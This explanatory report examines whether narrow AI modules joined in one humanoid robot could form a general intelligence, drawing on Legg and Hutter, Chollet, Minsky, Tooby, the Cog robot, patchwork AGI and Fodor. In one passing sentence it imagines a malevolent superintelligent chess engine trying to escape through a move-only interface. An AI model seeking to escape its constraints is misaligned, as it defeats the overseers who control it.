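# Could narrow AI modules combined in one humanoid robot become a general intelligence?

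## What is being asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform and learn tasks across many domains, including tasks its designers did not foresee. For most of the history of AI, researchers have built programs that each do one kind of thing, such as playing chess or labelling photographs, partly because more ambitious work had disappointed. In Engadget's *The evolution of cognitive architecture will deliver human-like AI*, one researcher recalled that "AI" once meant a broad set of human-like capabilities, that people over-promised, and that after a crash in the early 1980s the field to some extent scaled back to narrow AI.

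Narrow AI systems now exist for many tasks, and one proposal is that combining enough of them in one machine would produce a general intelligence. A humanoid robot is a concrete example, because a robot that moves about a house needs to see, walk, talk and plan, often at the same time. Whether the proposal could work depends heavily on what "general" and "combined" mean, and people who argue about it often mean different things by both words.

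### One robot and one errand

The example throughout is a humanoid robot that carries five AI systems. Five teams built them, each without the others in mind.

| System | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Walking controller | Joint angles, balance readings, a direction | Commands to the motors of the legs and arms |
| Object recogniser | Camera images | Names and positions of objects |
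| Speech system | Sound, or text to speak | Text, or sound |
| Route planner | A floor map, a start, a destination | A path |
| Chess engine | A position on the board | A move, and a score for the position |

The robot's owner is halfway through a game of chess when a piece falls off the table and rolls under the sofa. The owner asks the robot to fetch the piece and to say whether losing it would have meant losing the game.

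Fetching the object is difficult in itself. The speech system can turn the request into text, but the camera cannot yet see the object requested. The robot cannot stand under the sofa, so a path across the floor map solves only part of the problem. It then has to use its legs and arms to crouch and reach.

A chess engine can give a partial answer to the question about the missing piece by scoring the position with and without it and comparing the scores. But someone or something must first set up the two positions, which requires knowing which piece is missing. If it is a king, the position without it is illegal and the engine can't score it. A person might also point out that a coin on the empty square would work just as well, so nobody has to lose a game because a piece is under the sofa. The engine can't point this out because it outputs only moves and scores.

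### Narrow systems, modules and interfaces

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one kind of task, with inputs and outputs fitted to that task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the standard example. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him, would be useless until people reworked it.

A module is a part of a larger system that does its own job and exchanges only a limited set of signals, called its interface, with the other parts. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* points out that nearly all large programs are built this way, from separate functions that interact through selected inputs and outputs, which makes them easier to test, reuse and repair.

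"Narrow" and "module" describe different things, because a module can have broad abilities and still have a thin interface. The language model inside the chatbot ChatGPT covers a huge range of subjects, yet it passes its output to the surrounding code one word or word fragment at a time. The same essay gives the extreme example of a superintelligent, malevolent chess engine that is trying to escape but can output only chess moves. The rest of the robot receives only what a module's interface carries, however much goes on inside the module.

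### Breadth of skill and ease of learning

This report uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to perform and learn tasks across many domains, including tasks the designers did not foresee. This definition includes two abilities, and a machine can have one without much of the other. Breadth is the range of tasks the machine can do now, and learning efficiency is how little practice and built-in knowledge it needs to learn a new one.

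Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that would fit any machine or animal. They gathered definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is any situation that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, so a board game counts, and so does a living room. Their formal version adds up how well an agent $\pi$ does in every environment $\mu$ that a computer could in principle simulate:

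$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs ten extra bits of description counts about a thousandth as much. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the measure can only be approximated.

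Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, because that program can exploit simple regularities in almost every environment. By the same arithmetic, a robot with five specialist modules, none of which learns, has only a few small terms in its score, and a sixth module would add another small one.

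That verdict depends heavily on the weighting, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify the weights. Someone who weighted environments by how often they come up in a household would rate the five specialists much higher.

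Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards adaptation, since an agent that starts out ignorant but learns quickly can score well on it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the Google researcher Chollet (2019) found two ideas in their one-sentence definition, skill at tasks and adaptation to new ones, and argued that AI research had measured the first and neglected the second. He objected that developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying huge amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice but could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

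Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for prior knowledge, experience and how far the new situations differ from the old. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) roughly expresses this as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required.

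Chollet's formal set-up distinguishes an "intelligent system", which trains on a task, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen procedure for that task. The evaluation tests only the skill program. If nothing in the robot learns after delivery, all five of its modules are skill programs, and the engineers and training runs that produced them remain with the five teams. When a program merely records an engineer's solution, Chollet compares it to the ink and paper of a written proof.

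Suppose the teams keep adding modules, for laundry, draughts, piano tuning and so on, until the robot has five hundred. It would beat most people on a list of skills. Then the owner invents a card game and includes the robot. A child picks the game up in a few rounds, but the robot plays a thousand without improving, and the engineers come back to build module 501. The robot has a wide range of skills but cannot learn a new one by itself. Testing it on more tasks of the familiar kind would not expose this failure because, as Chollet notes of benchmarks with many tasks, developers who know the tasks beforehand can prepare for each of them. A modular robot need not have this limitation, since a module can contain its own learning procedure, but we can't tell whether one does by counting the robot's skills.

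The errand under the sofa needs the same precaution. If the engineers foresaw it and wrote a script for it, success is mostly evidence of the engineers' ability. Chollet uses "developer-aware generalization" to mean handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. He classes a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen as showing "broad" generalisation, which is flexibility within one domain such as housework. "Extreme" generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. General intelligence in his sense is extreme generalisation across the range of human tasks, and it comes in degrees.

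Learning efficiency may not capture all of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion reduces to it. Chollet himself says that his is not the one true definition. The choice of definition can reverse the answer, even when the evidence concerns the same systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked one claim against several families of definition: that current generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance but not under those based on skill acquisition. This split is more useful than the verdicts themselves, which may not last because one person chose and scored the definitions and the evidence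 dates from 2024 and 2025.

Whether the robot would be conscious is a separate question. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* tries to connect consciousness and intelligence, but it uses Chollet's definition of intelligence, in which "experience" means practice at a task and the system does not have to be conscious or feel anything. We can test how many things the robot can do, and how fast it learns new ones, without knowing whether it is conscious.

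### Three ways to be "in one robot"

Screwing five computers into one chassis combines them in a sense. It is the weakest of three senses that matter here.

Modules are *side by side* when they share a body but exchange no signals. In such a robot, the speech system transcribes the owner's request, but no other module receives the text. The chess engine plays superbly if somebody types in the position, and the planner finds a path if somebody enters a destination, so this robot could pass a long series of separate tests. However, it cannot begin the errand unless a person enters each module's output into the next.

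Modules are *connected* when people built or trained them separately and they exchange signals when they run. The recogniser's output can then reach the planner, and the planner's path can reach the walking controller. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* describes the same arrangement in software. If the moves of a game are sent from ChatGPT to the chess engine Stockfish and the replies are sent back, a chatbot that played worse than a beginner plays better than any human. Neither program changes, which is convenient but means the connection can carry only the distinctions the parts already make. If the recogniser labels every chessman "chess piece", the engine cannot distinguish a missing rook from a missing pawn, and an engineer has to notice this and fix it.

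Parts are *jointly trained* when their internal settings are adjusted together, so that an error in one part can lead to changes in another. Suppose the robot misjudges a chess position because it mistook a rook for a bishop. Training can then adjust both the recogniser and the part that scored the position. After enough such errors, the recogniser may learn to tell rooks from bishops, even though nobody assigned it that task. The usual training methods need to pass corrections back through every part in the chain, and a chess engine with hand-written rules would block them. If the parts are integrated even more closely, it becomes hard to identify separate parts at all. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* describes an early example, Gato, a single DeepMind model that plays many games, labels images, chats and operates a robot.

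The answer may well depend on how tightly the modules are coupled. The side-by-side robot can have a broad range of skills, at least on paper, and still fail at any task that needs two of them at once. The connected robot might manage the errand but fail at another that needs a signal nobody planned for. Joint training looks like the best prospect for learning across skills, but it would change the five original narrow systems, so even if it worked, people could disagree about whether combining narrow modules had succeeded.

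The argument easily slips between these meanings, as it did between two commenters under the forum post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*. One proposed adding a new module for each new problem, plus a supervisory module to arbitrate. The other replied that this works until somebody needs to talk to the machine, because a module for driving a car doesn't make a conversation module easier to build. Both could be right, because the proposal is about breadth and assumes connected modules, while the reply is about transfer, the improvement on one task that results from learning another.

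### The three positions

Some people think that enough specialised systems, joined in the right way, would be a general intelligence, even though none of them is general by itself. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held this view of the mind. The roboticist Tony Prescott holds it of AIs linked in a robot's body, in the University of Sheffield's *Put ChatGPT in C-3PO to make AI as intelligent as humans*.

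Others object that narrow systems cannot influence one another, so the robot would remain a collection of separate skills, however many it had. This objection has a precedent in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules that cannot use information from the rest of the mind.

Others hold that generality needs one integrated system from the start. The Towards Data Science article *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI* argues that designers cannot simply add memory, transfer and reasoning about one's own reasoning to a system that lacks them.

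## The view that specialised systems can add up to general intelligence

The argument for this view usually starts with the human mind. People are generally intelligent, and if a person's mind consists of many specialised parts, then specialised parts have added up to general intelligence at least once. The remaining problem is how to join them.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory and is the best-known defender of this view, developed it at length in *The Society of Mind* (1986). The difficulty of combining specialised programs, which the view's critics also raise, led him to it. As Minsky (1996) recalled in *Smart Machines*, researchers had programs that played chess, proved theorems or recognised printed characters, but no program could do another's job. Some people suggested fusing the programs into one, but nobody had a good idea of how to do it. Even in 1996 he thought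 it "almost impossible to get any two different AI programs to cooperate".

### Minsky's tower builder

Minsky's claim in the book's *Prologue* is that a mind can consist of many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents. His running example, introduced in *The World of Blocks*, is a child who stacks blocks into a tower. An agent called Builder is in charge, and the work goes roughly like this:

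1. Builder turns on Begin to start the tower. It then turns on Add over and over, until End signals that the tower is finished.
2. Add turns on Find, Get and Put.
3. Find needs See, which has to recognise a block whatever its colour, size and lighting, even when something partly hides it.
4. Get turns on Move, to bring the hand to the block, and Grasp, to pick it up.
5. Put turns on Move again, to carry the block to the top of the tower.

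From the outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, though inside it consists only of switches that turn each other on and off. Minsky attributes this knowledge to the "agency", meaning the whole group at work, and says that Builder as a single "agent" has none. He also requires that no agent be intelligent itself. A theory that broke this rule would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. Whenever an agent has to do something complicated, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler agents.

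The chain of command breaks down when two agents need each other's help, because neither can be in charge. In *Heterarchies*, See has to determine whether a scene contains two blocks or three, and could do so if Move pushed the front block aside. But Move needs See to check for obstacles in the way. Minsky solves this by allowing loops and giving the agents temporary memory, so that See can start a second job and still return to the first.

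A harder problem is how an agent that can send only very simple signals can specify what it needs from another. In *Exploitation*, an agent called Thirst needs a cup. It can turn on Find, but Find needs a picture of the cup to search for, and only See has one. In Minsky's solution, Thirst activates two connections, one that makes See "hallucinate" a cup and one that turns on Find. The signal can be tiny because See already has the picture, much as a person who says "please pass the cup" doesn't transmit an image of one. *Communication Among Agents* makes a related point about putting an apple into a pail. Once the first step has named the apple, later steps can refer to it as "it", and Move can get the apple's location without a message from Get.

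This is a fairly good reply to anyone who thinks a thin interface rules out cooperation. In the errand under the sofa, the speech system would only need to send a signal that the recogniser already responds to, not a picture of a rook. Minsky acknowledges that the scheme has limits. If See is busy with another object, Get picks up the wrong thing. He also writes in *Internal Communication* that if two agents have nothing in common, "no translation is conceivable". The chess engine and the walking controller may be such a pair.

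Builder was also a real program. *Easy Things Are Hard* describes how, in the late 1960s, Minsky, his collaborator Seymour Papert and their students connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer. They spent several years writing the hundreds of small programs it needed to stack children's blocks. When the vision programs made mistakes, the team added programs that checked a block's position using touch sensors in the fingers. Even an obvious rule such as "don't take a block that is holding up the tower" turned out to be hard to program. They wondered afterwards whether a thousand such small skills would be enough to fill a pail with sand.

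Minsky learned from this the value of having several methods for each job. One researcher's program found the edges of objects and another's found their surfaces, and neither was dependable alone. Similarly, a person who fails to recognise a friend's face can go by the voice or the walk. Minsky therefore thought a mind needs many methods, knowledge of when each one tends to fail, and ways to suppress it when it does. By his account in *Smart Machines*, extra methods made the first robot more robust, but neither it nor its descendants were ever really reliable.

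The tower builder shows how a skill can arise from parts that lack it, but it is much weaker evidence that generality can arise this way. In *Hierarchies*, Minsky concedes that Builder carries out fixed steps, doesn't plan, and has no way to deal with accidents. In Chollet's terms, it is a skill program. Whatever made Builder would have to account for the learning, and *The Agents of the Mind* lists "How do we make new agents and change old ones?" among the questions the theory must answer. Minsky's agents are also far smaller than the humanoid's five modules, and in the MIT robot one group wrote the agents to work together.

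### Tooby's iron law

Minsky based his argument for many parts largely on experience with programs that failed. John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that any intelligence small enough to exist has to be built from many parts. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) writes that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others".

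He argues that because the universe is vast and a brain is tiny, evolution kept programs that were small enough to fit and still gave large benefits. Such a program has to compress its input, which it does by discarding nearly all of it. For example, to label a rook correctly in any light, the robot's object recogniser must learn to ignore the light, which makes it useless for judging whether the curtains are open.

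If that is right, there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and adding more transistors to one program won't help. Intelligence grows when different programs, which Tooby calls "idiot savants", join the bundle. As the bundle grows, at least one program can handle a wider range of problems well, though there will always be some that none of them can.

Tooby doesn't think bundling is enough by itself and sets three conditions. One is that the architecture must identify the problems for which turning on a given program does more good than harm. Suppose two programs each solve 95% of the problems in their own field and 20% of those in the other's, and the problems come equally from both fields. Either program alone solves 57.5% of them. Choosing between the two at random gives the same result, so the second program adds nothing. If a selector picks the right program four times out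 of five, the pair solves 80%.

Tooby also asks for this judgement about every combination of programs. Five modules can be switched on in 31 combinations, and twenty modules in over a million, so nobody could keep listing the right uses by hand as modules are added.

Programs also tend to store information in their own formats, so someone has to build common formats, interfaces and translation protocols. For example, the route planner stores a floor map, while the walking controller stores joint angles. Finally, there have to be consistent rules about which program overrides which. Tooby gives the example of himself halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, with one program making him terrified of the drop and another driving him to climb on to safety.

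The essay asserts the law without measuring how much skill at one task reduces skill at others. Where skill does transfer between tasks, it looks like an exception to the law. The biological evidence also supports a narrower claim than it first appears to. Tooby says that natural selection evaluated neural programs "as integrated bundles", keeping them when the whole animal did better. That resembles joint training more than it does five teams delivering finished products.

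### Robots built from many systems

Roboticists at MIT tried to build a humanoid on similar principles in the 1990s. Their robot, Cog, had a torso, neck, arms and eyes, with 21 independent joint movements, and it could see, hear, and sense its balance and the positions of its joints. Rodney Brooks, who led the work, had earlier built robots from layers of simple behaviours, an approach called subsumption.

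Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues (1998), in *Alternative Essences of Intelligence*, objected to three assumptions of classical AI: that an intelligent system keeps one complete model of the world, that one central unit controls it, and that it processes everything with the same general-purpose machinery. They challenged the first assumption with an experiment in which people copied an arrangement of blocks while the experimenters secretly changed the display. People noticed only the most drastic changes, which suggests that they were getting information from the world as they needed it. They challenged the third assumption with a logic puzzle that people fail when the cards show letters and digits but solve easily when the cards show names and ages.

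Their evidence against central control came from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters showed a snow scene to one patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's leg to the left. The patient picked out a chicken head to go with the leg and a shovel to go with the snow. When asked why, the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. This answer came from the left hemisphere, which dominates speech and had not seen the snow. Brooks and colleagues concluded that people have multiple control systems. The surgery weakens this argument, because two halves that can run separately after a cut may still have worked under common control before it. The five-module robot could have a similar problem to the patient, because its speech system could give a fluent but false account of why the legs moved.

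A separate oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating rhythm, drove each joint in Cog's arms and adjusted its rhythm to what it sensed at that joint alone. The oscillators exchanged no signals and had no central controller. The two arms moved without coordination when the robot held nothing, but when the researchers put a Slinky between its hands, each arm could sense the other's pull through the spring and their movements synchronised.

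Systems that exchange no signals can still influence each other if they share a body, although this stretches the definition of "side by side" a little. But a spring transmits only force, which is enough for playing with a slinky but not for explaining which chess piece is missing.

Elsewhere in Cog the connections were explicit, and some of them let one system train another. When something moved and made a noise, the vision system's estimate of its position trained the hearing system to locate sounds. A map the robot had learned for moving its eyes to a target helped it learn to point. Brooks and colleagues listed integration among their four "essences" of human intelligence, alongside development, social interaction and having a body. They left open its central problem, which is how subsystems with conflicting goals can act coherently. By 1998 Cog had many separate abilities, and its makers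 said they were beginning to combine them.

Tony Prescott made the case again in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. According to the University of Sheffield, he argues that the most likely route to human-level AI is to connect several AIs with different specialities in a brain-like architecture, and then put them in a robot. He thinks a language model captures how words relate to each other but not how they relate to the world, and that connecting it to a vision system would supply some of what is missing.

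The body is supposed to supply the rest, because a robot can act on its surroundings, find out what happens and learn from it. Prescott thinks this is the way to a genuine understanding of the world and eventually to self-awareness. For the errand, this is at least plausible. A robot that has often groped under furniture would have learned something about "under the sofa" from experience, whereas a text-trained model has only descriptions of it. But having a body doesn't ensure that the modules learn from what it does. If the settings of all five are frozen, the robot will learn nothing from bumping into the sofa, however often it happens.

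Prescott also predicted that AI would be unable to make scientific discoveries until it had a brain-like architecture. This prediction now looks doubtful, at least for mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by one of its models, many with proofs that a computer can check.

### The argument from efficiency

Another argument for modular AI compares it to a company rather than a brain. The writer who paired ChatGPT with Stockfish pictured an advanced AI in which a manager AI assigns each task to a specialist. The manager doesn't need to be the smartest part, just as the manager of an engineering team doesn't need to be the best engineer.

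On this argument, specialised systems outperform general ones because they are designed for the task. A chess engine's search procedure suits the game, and its programmers have built in the rules, so it cannot make an illegal move. A language model that plays chess uses machinery optimised for predicting words. Even a very powerful general system, told to win a game of chess, might find that the easiest way was to run the chess engine Stockfish. People already rely on specialised tools in this way. With enough practice a person can learn to multiply large numbers mentally, but hardly anyone does because they can use a calculator.

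Another argument for combining specialised systems is that more data is available to train them. Suppose someone in 2023 wanted to produce video essays automatically. They could train one huge network on finished videos, but finished videos are scarcer than text, speech and images taken separately, and one training target would have to cover all three. Or they could have ChatGPT write the script, a voice program read it and an image generator illustrate it. The second plan was clearly better at the time. A company could also rent systems that other firms had already trained and debugged.

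Several of these 2023 examples are out of date. ChatGPT then failed at adding large numbers and needed a plug-in to the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha, but the strongest language models now solve research-level mathematics problems. The video example is also weaker, because a single model can now generate a clip with its sound. The chess example holds up better because it concerns efficiency. A language model that learned to play superbly would probably still use far more computation per move than a chess engine. The writer also acknowledged that specialised systems might lose to general ones, either because their rigid structure might hide a better method or because expertise in one field might transfer to another.

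The argument makes it likely that capable AI systems will use specialised tools, but it is less clear whether those tools are what would make the systems general. In the working examples, the manager is a language model or a person, and both can understand an unforeseen request and decide that it calls for a chess engine. By Minsky's rule, such a manager is someone hidden inside the machine. If the manager already has broad abilities, the specialists make the system better and cheaper to run, but they don't explain how it became general.

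### Compact and ensemble intelligence

In an online discussion, people interested in AI used the terms *compact* and *ensemble* for the two sides of this disagreement. General intelligence would be compact if one procedure, not itself a collection of narrower ones, worked efficiently on most real problems. It would be an ensemble if efficient performance always required many narrow problem-solvers and something to select or combine them.

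If intelligence comes from one compact procedure, improving that procedure should improve performance in nearly every field at once. If it comes from an ensemble of specialised systems, improving the chess system won't help with other fields, and each new field has to be learned more or less from scratch.

The writer who drew the contrast favoured the ensemble, partly because practice at a task seems to build dedicated circuits in the brain, and partly because of the "no free lunch" theorems. Under these theorems, roughly, all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But the real world is full of regularities that a single procedure might exploit. The writer called the post exploratory and was least confident about this part.

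A commenter then pointed out that "ensemble" could mean either a fixed set of specialists or a general process that builds new specialists when it needs them. The writer replied that they had mostly meant the second. Another reader asked what would learn new tasks if the set were fixed.

The difference is whether the engineers or the robot itself builds each new module. A robot that could build its own module for the owner's new card game would be both an ensemble and general in Chollet's sense. But its generality would then come from the process that builds the modules, which may well be compact, so the two sides would be closer than they sound.

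### Patchwork AGI

The most recent version of the view spreads the modules across many machines. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of AI agents that have complementary skills and tools but are not AGIs individually. An agent here is an AI system that can carry out tasks and use tools, and is far larger than one of Minsky's agents. The paper builds on earlier proposals such as Eric Drexler's, in which many task-limited services together supply superintelligent abilities.

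They illustrate the idea with a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A receives the request and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A turns the results into a summary.

Their economic reasoning resembles the efficiency argument. A single frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and this demand creates many specialists. The software wrapped around a model also favours specialisation, because instructions and checks that suit one field tend to hinder work in others. A better system for distributing tasks could then suddenly make the whole network more capable, even if no individual agent had improved.

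It would be hard to tell when such a network had become an AGI, because there is no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing for breadth by looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to meet a threshold for general intelligence. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, so a network could qualify even if someone had to add another agent for each new kind of task.

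One part of their case has dated quickly. They saw evidence of patchy abilities in most models' failure at software tasks that would take a skilled person more than about three hours. In May 2026 METR, which makes these measurements, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of 16 hours or more. As single models improve, fewer tasks require a patchwork of specialised systems, although a patchwork may still be cheaper.

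The patchwork is also an imperfect match for the humanoid robot. Its agents may all be copies of one language model, so they have much in common and can pass each other almost anything that fits in a document, which a walking controller couldn't read. The financial report shows what well-connected agents can do when they share a rich language, but the robot's five modules have no such language.

### What joins the parts

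Almost nobody in this camp claims that modules placed side by side are enough. Minsky's essay *Components and Connections* argues against that idea. A list of Builder's agents doesn't let anyone predict what Builder will do, he argues, any more than a list of people's individual skills predicts what a community will do, because the result also depends on which members communicate with each other. Tomašev and colleagues likewise write that without a way to communicate, skilled agents "would remain isolated systems". They think that shared communication standards may matter as much to general ability as the agents' own skills.

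On this view, whoever joins the robot's five modules together must add what the modules lack: common formats, a way to choose the right module for an unforeseen request, rules for resolving conflicts between them, and probably some process that makes new modules. Minsky's group wrote all the parts of its block-stacking system itself, and still needed several years and hundreds of programs to coordinate one hand and one eye.

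## The objection that narrow systems cannot influence one another

A common reply to the proposal is that five narrow systems in one robot are still only five narrow systems, because nothing that one of them knows can affect what another does. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Each narrow system reads only its own inputs and writes only its own outputs.
2. So no narrow system can change what another one does.
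3. General intelligence requires knowledge from one domain to bear on problems in another.
4. So a combination of narrow systems is not a general intelligence.

The argument appears mainly in informal discussion, and none of the writers discussed below puts it in exactly this form. Some use a phrase that comes close, such as Engadget's subheading "you can't just slap features together and hope to get an AGI", although that article was about a roboticist, Nathan Michael, who combines a robot's abilities as it learns them. Others make a related point that is easier to defend.

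### Counting the tasks

A little arithmetic, meant only as an illustration, shows why the objection is appealing. Suppose each of the robot's five modules can do 100 tasks, so the robot has 500 skills. Now count the pairings of two tasks that belong to different modules. Five modules form ten pairs, and each pair of modules offers 100 × 100 pairings of tasks:

$$\binom{5}{2} \times 100 \times 100 = 100{,}000$$

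Modules running side by side can do both tasks in a pairing, even at the same time, as when the robot crosses the room while the chess engine works out a move. But they can't use the result of one task in the other, so they can do none of the 100,000 joint tasks. A sixth module would add 100 skills and 50,000 pairings, so the gap between skills and joint tasks widens with each added module.

Most of these pairings, such as playing chess in order to balance on one leg, are useless. But if even one in a hundred were useful, there would be 1,000 useful joint tasks, twice the number of separate skills.

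Engineers could not close the gap by building a new module for each combination. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a similar complaint about theories of the human mind in his 2011 London Review of Books review of *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, by the psychologist Robert Kurzban. Kurzban had suggested that separate modules explain why people's preferences depend on context, with one module for coffee, one for wine and another for coffee in the morning. Fodor called this a bookkeeping error because it replaces a long list of preferences with an equally long list of modules.

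Connections require far fewer resources than modules, however. Ten connections, one for each pair of modules, could in principle serve all 100,000 pairings, but only if each connection can carry whatever its 10,000 pairings require. The count is therefore a good argument against leaving modules unconnected, but we can conclude little from it about connected ones until we know what the connections can carry.

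### What "cannot" would require

Most narrow systems respond only to their own inputs, but it doesn't follow that they can't influence one another, because an input can come from anywhere as long as it has the right format. A chess engine reads only chess positions, but it accepts a position from any person or program that can write one down. If one system's output has the format that another expects, or a short program can convert it, the first system can change what the second does. The relay between ChatGPT and Stockfish in *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* is a working counterexample.

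Modules that exchange no signals can still affect each other through the body, as Cog's arms did through the Slinky. But this influence wouldn't satisfy anyone who accepts the third premise, which is about knowledge. When the walking controller turns the robot around, the camera turns too, and the object recogniser gets a new view of the room but no information about why the legs moved.

The argument is stronger if the second premise becomes "no narrow system can use another's knowledge". This premise is true of side-by-side modules and, together with the third premise, implies that a robot made of them is not a general intelligence, however many skills it has. But the premise does not hold as a general rule for connected modules.

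Peter Voss, the chief executive of the AI company Aigo.ai, comes closest to arguing that narrow systems strictly cannot influence one another. He writes in Towards Data Science that their architectures, algorithms and data representations differ so much that they would typically be "impossible to combine", let alone able to support each other. Differences in format alone don't make systems impossible to combine, because programmers convert between formats all the time. The route planner produces a line on a floor map and the walking controller needs a direction, but a fairly short program can convert one into the other.

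Differences in content are a greater obstacle. Nothing in the walking controller corresponds to a rook, so no converter could give it the chess engine's conclusions about one. As Minsky remarked, translation is impossible between agents that have nothing in common. But the two modules may never need to communicate directly. If the game is lost without the rook, a planner could treat the search for it as urgent and request a faster walk, which the controller can carry out without knowing anything about chess.

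Anyone defending "cannot" would have to find two modules that must cooperate to perform a task, then show that no chain of converters and intermediaries could link them. Voss gives no such example. His point is stronger as a warning about the work involved, because each pair of incompatible systems needs its own converter, which somebody has to maintain.

### The work in the middle

A more cautious version of the objection is that narrow systems can influence one another only if something connects them. This is true almost by definition, but it matters because most of the intelligence may be in the connecting part.

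In an online discussion of language models, one commenter doubted that anyone could "hotwire together" modules that are superhuman only in narrow domains and get a powerful generalist "without doing a lot of work in the middle". The commenter made an exception for a system that gave the language model GPT-3 a Python interpreter to run programs and a retrieval mechanism to look up stored text, since GPT-3 was already a generalist and the other parts mainly extended its abilities. The discussion also included the suggestion that language models can join modules in surprising ways and make them more general, which would weaken the original doubt.

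Both remarks seem right. A language model placed between the robot's modules could turn the owner's request into a search, work out which piece is missing and set up the two chess positions. The original objection would then be wrong about this robot. But the language model would have the same role as the manager AI described earlier, so the robot's success would be weak evidence that narrow systems are enough.

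Fodor's review contains a more basic version of the problem. Someone who believes one thing and believes another will usually believe the two together. If one module holds the first belief and another holds the second, something has to combine them. In the older theories Fodor preferred, an "executive" does this by finding both on its list of beliefs and adding their combination. Kurzban describes the mind as a bundle of modules with no executive, and Fodor thought this view could not explain how the beliefs are combined.

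The robot has a small version of the same difficulty. Its recogniser may detect that White's rook is gone, and its chess engine may calculate that White loses without a rook, but the robot cannot answer its owner unless something combines the two results. In the forum exchange about driverless cars mentioned earlier, someone claimed that general intelligence evolved by stacking narrow modules. One reply was that Legoland is also made of stacked bricks, but nobody could derive it by generalising from a blue brick.

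Engineers could test how much of the robot's generality depends on the language model by replacing it with a fixed table of rules, leaving the five specialists alone, and giving the robot errands that nobody had foreseen. If the robot failed at nearly all of them, that would mean the specialists contributed skills and the language model contributed most of the generality. Engineers should also test the language model without the specialists, because an errand that fails both ways would show that the robot needs the combination.

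### Fodor's encapsulated modules

Modules can be connected and still exchange too little information. Fodor developed the best-known argument about this, though he was writing about people rather than robots. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) defends a form of faculty psychology, the view that the mind contains many fundamentally different kinds of mechanism. Fodor thought that perception and language depend on modules but that thinking does not. Dietrich and Fields summarise his view as a set of encapsulated modules and a central processor that is not encapsulated.

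According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), an encapsulated system can use only its inputs and its own database while it works, not information held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor's example was a parser, which works out the structure of a sentence somebody hears. A parser for English can use the sound of the words and the grammar of English, but nothing else the listener knows.

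Visual illusions are the usual evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows they are equal, so the visual system apparently can't use this knowledge.

Encapsulation makes modules fast. People can repeat speech as they hear it, about a quarter of a second behind the speaker, and they could hardly do so if they had to check each syllable against everything they knew. The philosopher John Collins, reviewing Fodor's later work, describes modules as giving up truthfulness and depth of output for speed.

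A module's output is limited as well. The rest of the mind has access to the final result but not the intermediate steps, and the result is "shallow", which roughly means that it takes little computation and is not very specific. A visual module might output the category "dog" or "chair", but not "proton". A recogniser that labels every chessman "chess piece" has a shallow output in much this sense, and a chess engine that outputs a score without reasons gives other systems no access to its intermediate steps.

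In Fodor's theory, modules pass their results to central systems, which decide what to believe and direct behaviour. He claimed that a mind made only of encapsulated modules could not do the central systems' job, but he did not claim that modules have no influence on each other.

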